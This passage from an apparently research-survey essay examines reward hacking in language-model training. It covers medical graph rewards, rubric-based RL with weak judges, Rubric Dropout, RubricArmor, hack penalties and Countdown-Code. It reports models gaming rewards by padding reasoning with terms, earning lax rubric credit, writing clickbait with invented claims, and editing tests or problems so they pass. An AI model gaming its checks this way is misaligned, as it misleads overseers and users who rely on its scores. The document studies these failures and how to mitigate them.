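To use this exploit, the model needs enough medical knowledge to have some idea of which entities are relevant. It would also lose reward if the extra terms led it to the wrong option. The exploit is therefore more limited than putting "shocking" in every headline. Under the gated reward, it would mostly produce correct answers with reasoning padded with unneeded terms.

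Such reasoning may be difficult to spot. Stephen and Jha give an example about mice with impaired movement. They say the model follows a path from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement, but the reasoning they print mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum. It describes the symptoms, repeats much of the wording of the correct option and rules out the others. The answer is right, but the example doesn't show that the model followed the path. For future work, they suggest systematically studying how well the model's reasoning matches the paths.

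A stricter reward would check each claimed relation. A language model could do this, but it would need to be reliable. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues trained language models to judge candidate paths through the same medical database. According to Kansal and Jha, the approach was brittle and transferred poorly to diagnosis.

Neither graph-reward study measured whether hacking fell. Stephen and Jha say that their reward "successfully mitigates" it, but their main evidence is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A model that recited terms and neglected the answers would have scored worse, so accuracy is relevant. But it doesn't show whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning or from a guess with the right vocabulary. To find out, experts would need to assess the reasoning at several points in training, ideally without seeing the path. If the path reward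 kept rising while their assessments got worse, the model would be hacking the reward.

Kansal and Jha do report reward hacking with a different reward, meant to measure the quality of the model's thinking. It gave half the score for writing more than 20 characters and the rest for words such as "first" and "therefore" and for numbered lists. Combining this reward with the path reward, the ordinary answer reward and a reward for resembling a larger model's reasoning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 55.2 per cent. They suggest that the rewards conflicted or that the model hacked them, but don't establish which.

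### Errors and gaps in the graph

A knowledge graph can contain mistakes, and so can the questions a language model writes from it. One of Kansal and Jha's examples describes a patient with a tumour in the small intestine and low antibody levels. The answer key attributes the low levels partly to overactivation of complement, a group of immune proteins. But the patient's levels of the complement proteins C3 and C4 are normal, and nothing else in the question suggests overactivation. A model that learned to follow this key would learn to ignore evidence.

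Stephen and Jha built their graph from a single textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*. A language model extracted the facts, and two others had to agree that each was accurate. This check removed 1,843 facts, almost a quarter of those extracted, and left 6,157. Another model then proposed further links, which went through the same check. The final graph has 19,755 facts, more than two-thirds of them from this expansion. The check will miss any error that both checking models share.

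These errors are hard to detect from the results, because the training questions, the path rewards and the test questions all come from one graph. A model that learns a false fact from the graph may score higher on the test. The shared source also favours the specialised models over the general ones, which had no chance to learn the graph's quirks. Questions that doctors or neuroscientists wrote without using the graph would be a better test.

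Gaps in the database cause a different problem, because a model that reasons correctly from facts that aren't on the path gets a lower reward than one that follows the expected route. With the gate and the cap, the reward falls by at most 0.8, so a correct answer reached by an unexpected route still scores higher than a wrong one. The textbook edition dates from 2013, and Stephen and Jha acknowledge that their model will not learn about more recent discoveries from it.

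### Training on rules as well as facts

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) do take account of relations in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. They ask a model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a daffodil a flower?", and measure the probability it gives to "yes". They then train it to give answers that agree with a set of rules.

Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let p₁ be the model's probability that a daffodil is a flower and p₂ its probability that a daffodil is mortal. The rule fails only if the first statement is true and the second is false. Treating the two answers as independent, the semantic loss is

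−log(probability that the rule holds) = −log(1 − p₁ · (1 − p₂))

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.6, the rule holds with probability 0.64 and the loss is 0.45. Training can reduce the loss by raising p₂, as intended. But it can also lower p₁ to 0.1, which cuts the loss to 0.04 and teaches the model that a daffodil probably isn't a flower.

Adding the known fact that a daffodil is a flower closes this loophole. Both statements must then be true, so the loss becomes −log(p₁ · p₂). It starts at 0.62 and would rise to 2.8 if p₁ fell to 0.1. Rules therefore work better when developers also supply the facts that the rules apply to.

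Calanzone and colleagues tested the method on BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules. About 90 per cent of the facts are false statements, such as "an albatross is a flower". When they fine-tuned a small model on a limited set of facts in the ordinary way, it learned to answer "false" to almost everything. It scored 0.03 on F1, a measure of factual accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises this behaviour. A model trained with the semantic loss on the same facts plus the rules scored 0.96. With 75 per cent of the available facts, ordinary training scored 0.97 and the semantic loss 0.95. As with the headline hypotheses, the added knowledge helped most when data were scarce.

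They also trained LLaMA-2-7B, a larger model, with different sets of rules. Training on implications and their known facts raised factual accuracy from 0.27 to 0.98. But consistency between statements and their negations fell from 0.34 to 0.01, so the model nearly always gave the same verdict on "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". The implication rules didn't mention negation. Adding rules about negation raised that consistency to 0.82 but reduced factual accuracy to 0.75. The average over all the measures was 0.80 for the combined rules, 0.66 for implications alone and 0.35 for ordinary fine-tuning.

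This comes closer to testing for reward hacking than the graph-reward studies do, because Calanzone and colleagues measured consistency with rules that were not part of the training. The model scored almost perfectly on the trained rules despite a serious failure elsewhere. The method also depends on the rules being correct. These experiments cover short yes-or-no answers, which make it easy to tell what the model accepts as true, whereas a long medical explanation would first need to be broken into statements.

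### Checking whether an explanation supports its answer

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) work with longer text in *RLearner-LLM*, where models explain the correct answers to university questions in biology, medicine and law. The researchers argue that ordinary preference data reward polished writing more than sound logic, because both people and language-model judges tend to prefer longer responses.

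To correct this, they use a small entailment model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, to estimate the probability that an explanation implies the correct option. The only outside knowledge is the answer key, which the model applies to the whole explanation.

Entailment is easy to exploit, since a text that repeats the correct option also implies it. Bao and colleagues report that training on entailment alone produces short snippets that repeat the answer. They therefore combine it with a score from another language model that rates the quality of the explanation. In the simpler of their two versions, each explanation's score is

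0.5 · entailment + 0.5 · quality rating

with both parts scaled from 0 to 1. They form preference pairs from explanations whose scores differ by at least 0.05, then train on the pairs with DPO. The other version multiplies the two parts, subtracts a penalty for length and rejects explanations that cover too little of the correct option.

Entailment improved in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. The largest gains were with LLaMA-2-13B, whose score on one set of biology questions rose from 0.056 before DPO to 0.321. But DPO on the quality rating alone raised it to 0.297, so the entailment signal added little. Qwen3-8B's score on the same questions fell with every method, from 0.196 before DPO to 0.142 with entailment alone, 0.137 with the quality rating alone and 0.182 with the better combination.

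It's also unclear what the higher scores mean, because the same entailment model built the preference pairs and graded the results. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. In their main example, about energy use during sprinting, the entailment score rises from 0.001 to 0.943. The improved explanation includes the correct option almost word for word, which could account for most of the increase even if the reasoning were no better.

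As an outside check, Bao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare pairs of explanations. It chose the trained Qwen3-8B model over the version before DPO in 95 of 100 cases. But it chose LLaMA-2-13B before DPO over a version trained on the quality rating in 69 of 100 cases, although the trained version had much higher entailment. Bao and colleagues take the first result as support for their method and attribute the second to the judge's bias towards longer explanations. That bias may be real, but it also makes the first result harder to trust. Subject experts could settle this by checking the explanations for logical errors without knowing which model wrote them.

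## What happens when experts' standards become a scoring rubric?

A database of facts is most useful when a question has a known answer, but many questions don't, such as what to tell a parent whose baby has a fever. For these, developers can turn what an expert would look for into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model judge which criteria each answer meets. In medical experiments, training on rubrics raised the rubric score, but judges that compared answers without a rubric usually preferred those of the model from before this training. The training judge often gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. The rubrics also had few criteria for what an answer should leave out.

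### How a rubric becomes a reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, and its reward as a weighted sum of the scores on those criteria. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate

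reward = (weight of good features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

where a fault with a weight of −4 counts as 4.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A baby this young with a fever needs to see a doctor urgently. The brief answer in the table says only that a doctor must see the baby today. The long answer gives plenty of advice about home care and suggests seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than a few days. The rubric and its weights are invented.

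| Criterion | Weight | Brief answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby today | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Advises frequent feeds | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The long answer earns 11 of the 16 points and the brief one earns 9, even though the long answer's main advice is dangerous. A careless judge might also accept "see a doctor if the fever lasts" as meeting the first criterion, which would raise the long answer's reward to 1. If the long answer also falsely claimed that teething causes high fevers, it would lose no points, because no criterion covers that claim.

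In the experiments below, the rubric score is the whole reward, so the rubric itself is the proxy.

These experiments also used few expert-written standards. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, but training needs many more rubrics, so developers usually have language models write them. Mahmoud and colleagues took theirs from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one RubricHub rubric, for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. Some criteria are medically sensible, such as stating that it mostly affects children between 1 and 4. Another requires two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice each, which a model can satisfy without any useful knowledge of the injury.

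### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward comes from the judge.

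On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge disagreed with the panel about 17 per cent of medical criteria and 24 per cent of science criteria, compared with 8 per cent in both subjects for the strong judge. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were too generous. To see whether training took advantage of them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria the judge had just started to credit, and calculated

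exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the weak judge in medicine.

The rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Once a model has made the easy improvements, fewer new credits can be genuine, so mistakes make up a larger share even if their number hasn't grown. The scores over time are better evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the judge's own reward kept rising. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to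 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The model trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain but still finished above where it started on both measures.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, it inferred something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

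According to *MetaRubric* (2026), if a generic statement earns the same credit as the specific advice the criterion requires, GRPO has no basis for favouring the advice when it compares a group of responses. Training may then reinforce an answer that leaves the advice out.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely the models agreed with medical experts on a separate set of answers, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel members did, and the weak judge nearly as closely, so some of what counts as exploitation may be ordinary disagreement between models.

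Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to spot the turning point without a panel. They gave the model the rubric x's answer would be scored on, had it write answers y to the prompt x, and then measured how probable those answers were without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, rubric)] per token

The gap rises towards zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, what it would have written with it. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the weak judge's reward did not indicate when to stop training.

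The test also showed that the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it had the rubric in its prompt, about twice the best score from training with the weak judge and no rubric in the prompt. Prompting can't replace training, because the rubric contains much of the answer and nobody has a rubric for each new question from a patient. But the result suggests that the model could already write most of what the criteria required, and that training mainly had to teach it what to include.

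### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a perfect judge can't apply a criterion that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it compared the answers without them.

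The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics. The last column gives the changes for the same trained model on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
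| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the balance of the criteria. They had a language model classify 12,956 of them and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, and an unlisted fault loses no points, as happened with the fourth headline in the earlier example.

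The model changed as one would expect from this imbalance. The share of the criteria for presence that it met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the figure for avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer, rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more of the criteria for presence also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher, so the extra errors seem to have come mostly from making more claims.

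This evidence is correlational because nobody in the study trained a model on rubrics with a different balance. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 per cent of their weight to avoiding faults. That balance can't explain the smaller drops in the table, because the model didn't train on those rubrics and the judges didn't use them for these ratings. Differences between the prompts are a more likely reason.

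How strongly the judges preferred the untrained model also depends on their instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Most doctors would probably agree with this rule, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, and no doctors compared the two models.

A stronger judge reduced both failures but eliminated neither. Replacing the weak training judge with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Yet even in science, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version. A stronger judge can also make hacking harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes an experiment in which training against judges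 that reason before scoring produced answers that also fooled the more capable judge used for evaluation.

### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion. An answer can then miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points on easy, less important criteria, as the long answer about the baby's fever does.

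After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Practising clinicians had written the second set to check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. A language model applied both sets of criteria. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that prompt.

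They also edited the untrained model's answers to see what changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Scores rose to 36.8 on the clinicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed criteria. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so summing the criteria explains part of the problem. But the untrained model still made the right decision much more often.

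The choice of groups matters. If the first two criteria for the baby's fever formed a group, the long answer would get no credit for its warning signs, and its reward would fall from 0.69 to 0.50. The brief answer lists no warning signs, so it would lose the credit for its urgent advice, and its reward would fall from 0.56 to 0.25. The long answer, which is dangerous, would still score higher. An essential decision should be in a group that an answer can't fail because of a minor omission.

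Simpler fixes didn't work. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent did not change the clinicians' score, which suggests that length alone wasn't the problem. A stronger KL penalty restored the score only once the model had stopped learning. The damage also depended on the subject. In creative writing and general dialogue, both judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the trained model.

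### Leaving out criteria at random

Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as overfitting to one fixed version of it. Yang, Guo and colleagues adapt dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. Ordinary dropout switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one part. Rubric Dropout leaves a random fraction f of the criteria out of the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. The remaining criteria are the same for all responses to a prompt, so the scores stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

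This makes the reward for a narrow trick less reliable. Let aₖ be the number of points by which a response beats its group's average on criterion k, counting the weight. If each criterion drops out independently, the response's lead in points has

mean = (1 − f) · sum of aₖ

variance = f · (1 − f) · sum of aₖ²

Suppose one response gains its whole lead of 1 point from a single criterion, and another gains 0.1 points from each of ten. With f at 0.5, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second. The noisier signal should slow learning of the narrow trick, although the trick's average reward relative to everything else stays the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it caused their results.

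They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers every 20 steps. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which contains 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores as percentages, averaged over steps 400 to 600, along with the highest score the ordinary run reached.

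| Test and model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Peak with no dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| ResearchQA, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| ResearchQA, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
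| ResearchQA, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

The largest gains are 3 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. But the ordinary run's peak is higher than the late average with dropout in every row. A developer who saved the model regularly and kept the best version would do better than one who used dropout and trained to the end. Picking the highest of many scores overstates the peak slightly, but not by the 10 points or more on ResearchQA. Finding the peak requires a more reliable judge than the one used in training, though only for occasional checks. Dropout is more useful to developers who have no good way to tell when to stop.

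The medical gains are also uncertain. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran most settings once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50 per cent dropout. The 3-point gain comes from one run, which scored 26.2. The other scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout.

They recommend dropping 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. They compared five rates on HealthBench-Hard with the largest model. Dropping 50 per cent of the criteria raised the score by 2.0 points and dropping 40 per cent raised it by 0.4, but dropping 60 per cent lowered it by 0.5, perhaps because too few criteria were left to describe a good answer. They also tried POW3R, an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's responses differ most. It scored 1.2 points below ordinary training. Each result came from a single run, so differences this small could be chance.

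Rubric Dropout mainly addresses the judge's mistakes. In the largest model, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected fell from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent on ResearchQA, and from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent on HealthBench-Hard. Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. These tests also wouldn't show whether dropout made answers more concise or relevant overall, because Sonnet graded with rubrics too.

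Repeated criteria weaken the method. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow has three criteria about the age after which the injury becomes rare. With independent dropout at 50 per cent, all three disappear only one time in eight, and a model can earn credit for the same sentence the other seven times. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so all three disappear half the time. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and model size. However, the 2.8-point gain is over the worse of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs with ordinary dropout, and the better one beat both runs with Block Dropout.

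### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor tries to find the missing criteria before a model can exploit their absence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, start with a rubric that a language model has written from the prompt alone, then improve it in a loop:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
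2. The judge checks that the answer really does get full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is present and serious.
4. A repairer revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The loop keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

The repair loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer says Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the loop adds a criterion to catch the error. The same process would probably reveal that the rubric for the baby's fever doesn't penalise an answer that blames teething.

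Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor gave the better answer the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs, compared with 70.1 per cent for the original rubrics and 74.0 per cent for the best of seven other ways of generating rubrics. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came more from better criteria than from additional ones.

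Better accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee better training, as Liu and Wang (2026) found with their own rubric method in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained three small models on 2,000 user prompts and compared RubricArmor with four other sources of rubrics. RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including all those that corrected for length or style. On HealthBench-Hard, where doctors wrote the criteria, the models trained with RubricArmor scored 2.0 to 3.3 points higher than their untrained versions and 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than models trained with the next best method.

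These results show that the rubrics are better, but they are only weak evidence that RubricArmor prevents hacking. With 128 prompts per update and three passes through the data, each model had only about 47 updates. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang, Guo and colleagues, scores on the medical tests didn't start to fall until after step 200. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that planted eight biases in a judge. Models took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. A longer run, with regular checks by judges that don't use the rubric, would be a better test.

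RubricArmor addresses incomplete and vague rubrics. It may also reduce the judge's mistakes, because each repaired criterion must state the facts needed to check it. On two of the three groups of tests, the relative gain was largest with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge tried. But the same language model serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so the loop will miss any error the model can't detect. In medicine, a doctor could act as quality judge for the most serious cases, which would bring outside knowledge into the rubric and focus the doctor's time on answers that have already exploited it.

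## Does penalising exploits that are already known work?

RubricArmor looks for exploits before training begins. Developers who have already seen a model hack its reward can subtract points for that behaviour in later training, or remove examples of it from the training data. These remedies have reduced hacking in headline writing and programming, and in one of two small medical models. They worked best where a program could recognise every hack. In simulations of real regulations, the penalties applied to bad outcomes instead of to the exploits themselves, and making those penalties 20 times larger did little to stop a model from finding loopholes.

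### Answers without reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning in a marked section, then the letter of the answer. Other researchers had found that models rewarded for correct answers sometimes gave the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or wrote their reasoning outside the section. Tarek and Beheshti penalise both:

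total reward = correctness − 0.5 · early answer − 0.3 · text before the section

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. To detect an early answer, a program measures how similar the reasoning section is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity passes a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. The other penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

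They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions, then tested them on 200 exam questions and 200 health questions from another dataset. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam hacking | Other accuracy | Other hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama, trained without penalties | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama, trained with penalties | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
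| Qwen, untrained | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

The penalties clearly reduced hacking in Qwen on both sets of questions. Llama hacked less on the exam questions but slightly more on the other set, where its accuracy also fell. Each test had only 200 questions, so chance could explain all of Llama's changes.

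The same detectors set the penalties and measure the hacking rates, so a model that had learned to get past them would appear to have stopped hacking. Most of the evidence also concerns the simpler penalty, which is for text before the reasoning section. When Tarek and Beheshti varied the detectors' thresholds, such text occurred in 13 per cent of responses without the penalties and 2 per cent with them. Early answers occurred in no more than 1 per cent of responses even without the penalties, so there was little room for a reduction.

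They also asked 15 people to compare responses from the penalised Llama model and the untrained one. They report that people chose the penalised model more than five times as often, but their test statistic is too small for that ratio, so one of the figures must be wrong. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the rest of the training.

Neither penalty contains any medical knowledge. They would work just as well on law exams, and they don't measure whether the reasoning in the marked section is sound.

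### Impossible and vague diagnoses

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use a penalty that does depend on medical knowledge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under a microscope, lists possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and requests further tests. A larger model then checks the list against the correct diagnosis. If the correct diagnosis is in position i, the list earns

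e^(−i/τ) / (sum of e^(−j/τ) over every position j in the list)

where τ sets how quickly the credit falls from one position to the next. In a list of three with τ at 0.8, the correct diagnosis earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. The model can earn another 0.1 by requesting suitable tests.

Hua and colleagues found that models added rare diseases to every list, which could occasionally match. The formula barely discourages this, since adding a fourth disease only lowers the credit for a correct first choice from 0.73 to 0.72. Some diagnoses were impossible, such as a disease that a patient of that sex can't have. Models also named categories so broad that the checking model accepted them as a match for many diseases.

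The checking model tests for impossible diagnoses by looking for conflicts with the correct diagnosis and with basic medical facts. It tests for vague ones by using the diagnoses that doctors ruled out in the original case report. For example, if the correct diagnosis is follicular lymphoma and the doctors ruled out mantle cell lymphoma and marginal zone lymphoma, the answer "lymphoma" is too vague because it fits all three. Comparing the answer with only the correct diagnosis wouldn't reveal this, because the patient does have lymphoma.

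A response that fails either check loses 0.3 and counts as having missed the diagnosis. Without the credit for tests, a list of three diagnoses with the correct one first would therefore score −0.3 instead of 0.73 if one of the other two were impossible. The check for vague answers is limited because only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of rejected diagnoses.

The trained model's first list included the correct diagnosis in 64.8 per cent of test cases, compared with 49.3 per cent for an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. After seeing test results, the trained model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 38.2 per cent of cases, compared with 31.4 per cent for the untrained model. Three language models judged these answers. None of them had checked the lists during training, so it is less likely that the trained model was merely exploiting its own checker. A human expert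 who reviewed 50 cases also found the trained model more accurate.

However, the main experiments vary only the ranking formula and the simulator that supplies test results. None of them removes the hacking penalty, so the improvement could have come entirely from the rest of the training.

### Taking the check away from a headline writer

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, tested the effect of the protective part of their reward by removing it. They work at Baidu, and their system writes headlines for a news and video feed with more than 100 million daily users. A 14-billion-parameter model writes several headlines for each item, and a second model picks one for each reader.

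The main part of the reward is a predicted-click score from a model trained on 8 million pairs of headlines. Smaller terms reward suitable length, differences from the original headline and variety within the set. The quality term adds to the reward if a model finds the headline safe and factually consistent with the article, and imposes a penalty if not.

The agreement score in the table measures how far the article's content supports the headlines. Higher is better in both columns.

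| Training | Predicted clicks | Agreement with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| Without the quality term | 12.79 | 47.32 |
| Without the quality and variety terms | 12.86 | 44.32 |

Removing the quality term raised the predicted-click score from 11.38 to 12.79, but agreement between headlines and articles fell from 80.17 to 47.32. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model produced clickbait and invented claims that the click predictor scored highly. With the quality term, the model kept about 60 per cent of the increase in predicted clicks over imitation, and its headlines agreed with the articles better than before.

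In a live test, the full system increased clicks by 2.57 per cent and reading time by 0.87 per cent compared with the original headlines. Chen and colleagues take the longer reading time as evidence that the headlines weren't clickbait, which is reasonable, since readers who feel cheated are likely to leave. But the live test didn't include the version without the quality term, so we don't know whether that version, which had a higher predicted score, would have drawn more real clicks.

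In the Upworthy study, a direct penalty on clickbait did not improve every measure. Chen and colleagues' quality term may work better because it checks each headline against the article instead of looking for signs of clickbait. The suggested judge for the three-headline example works the same way.

### A task where every hack is visible

A model that checks headlines can make mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a simple program can identify every hack. It uses the Countdown numbers game, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3 and 10 can reach 16 with 10 + 2 · 3.

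The model receives two files, one containing a problem with a blank for the solution and the other containing a test that checks the solution. It returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original problem. The model can therefore hack the reward by changing the problem or rewriting the test.

Khalifa and colleagues trained models to imitate about 15,600 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every response that passed the test, a common way to filter training data, and about 1.2 per cent of those responses were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to hack when it went straight to reinforcement learning, but it ended up hacking 96 per cent of the time when it first imitated these responses.

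To discourage this, they changed the reward to

1 for solving the problem, 1 − p for passing by a hack, and 0 for failing the test

with p at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A hack still earns more than an honest failure. The penalty can work anyway, because Khalifa and colleagues trained with GRPO, which compares each response with its group's average. Suppose that three of eight responses solve the problem, three hack it and two fail. With p at 0.25, a hack earns 0.75 and the average is 0.66, so training makes hacking more likely. With p at 0.75, a hack earns 0.25 and the average is 0.47, so training makes hacking less likely. But if three responses hack the problem and the other five fail, the hacks beat the average at either setting. The penalty therefore depends on the model solving some of the problems honestly.

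All three penalties brought hacking below 20 per cent, and larger ones worked better. The model also kept getting better at solving the problems. Instructions not to edit the test reduced hacking faster, but the stricter version left the model unable to solve any problems.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested the penalised model on two sets of ordinary programming problems, where the usual hack was to hard-code the answers to the visible tests. The table shows the percentage of solutions passing those tests that another language model judged to be hacks.

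| Test | Trained without a penalty | Trained with the largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 0.14 | 0.03 |

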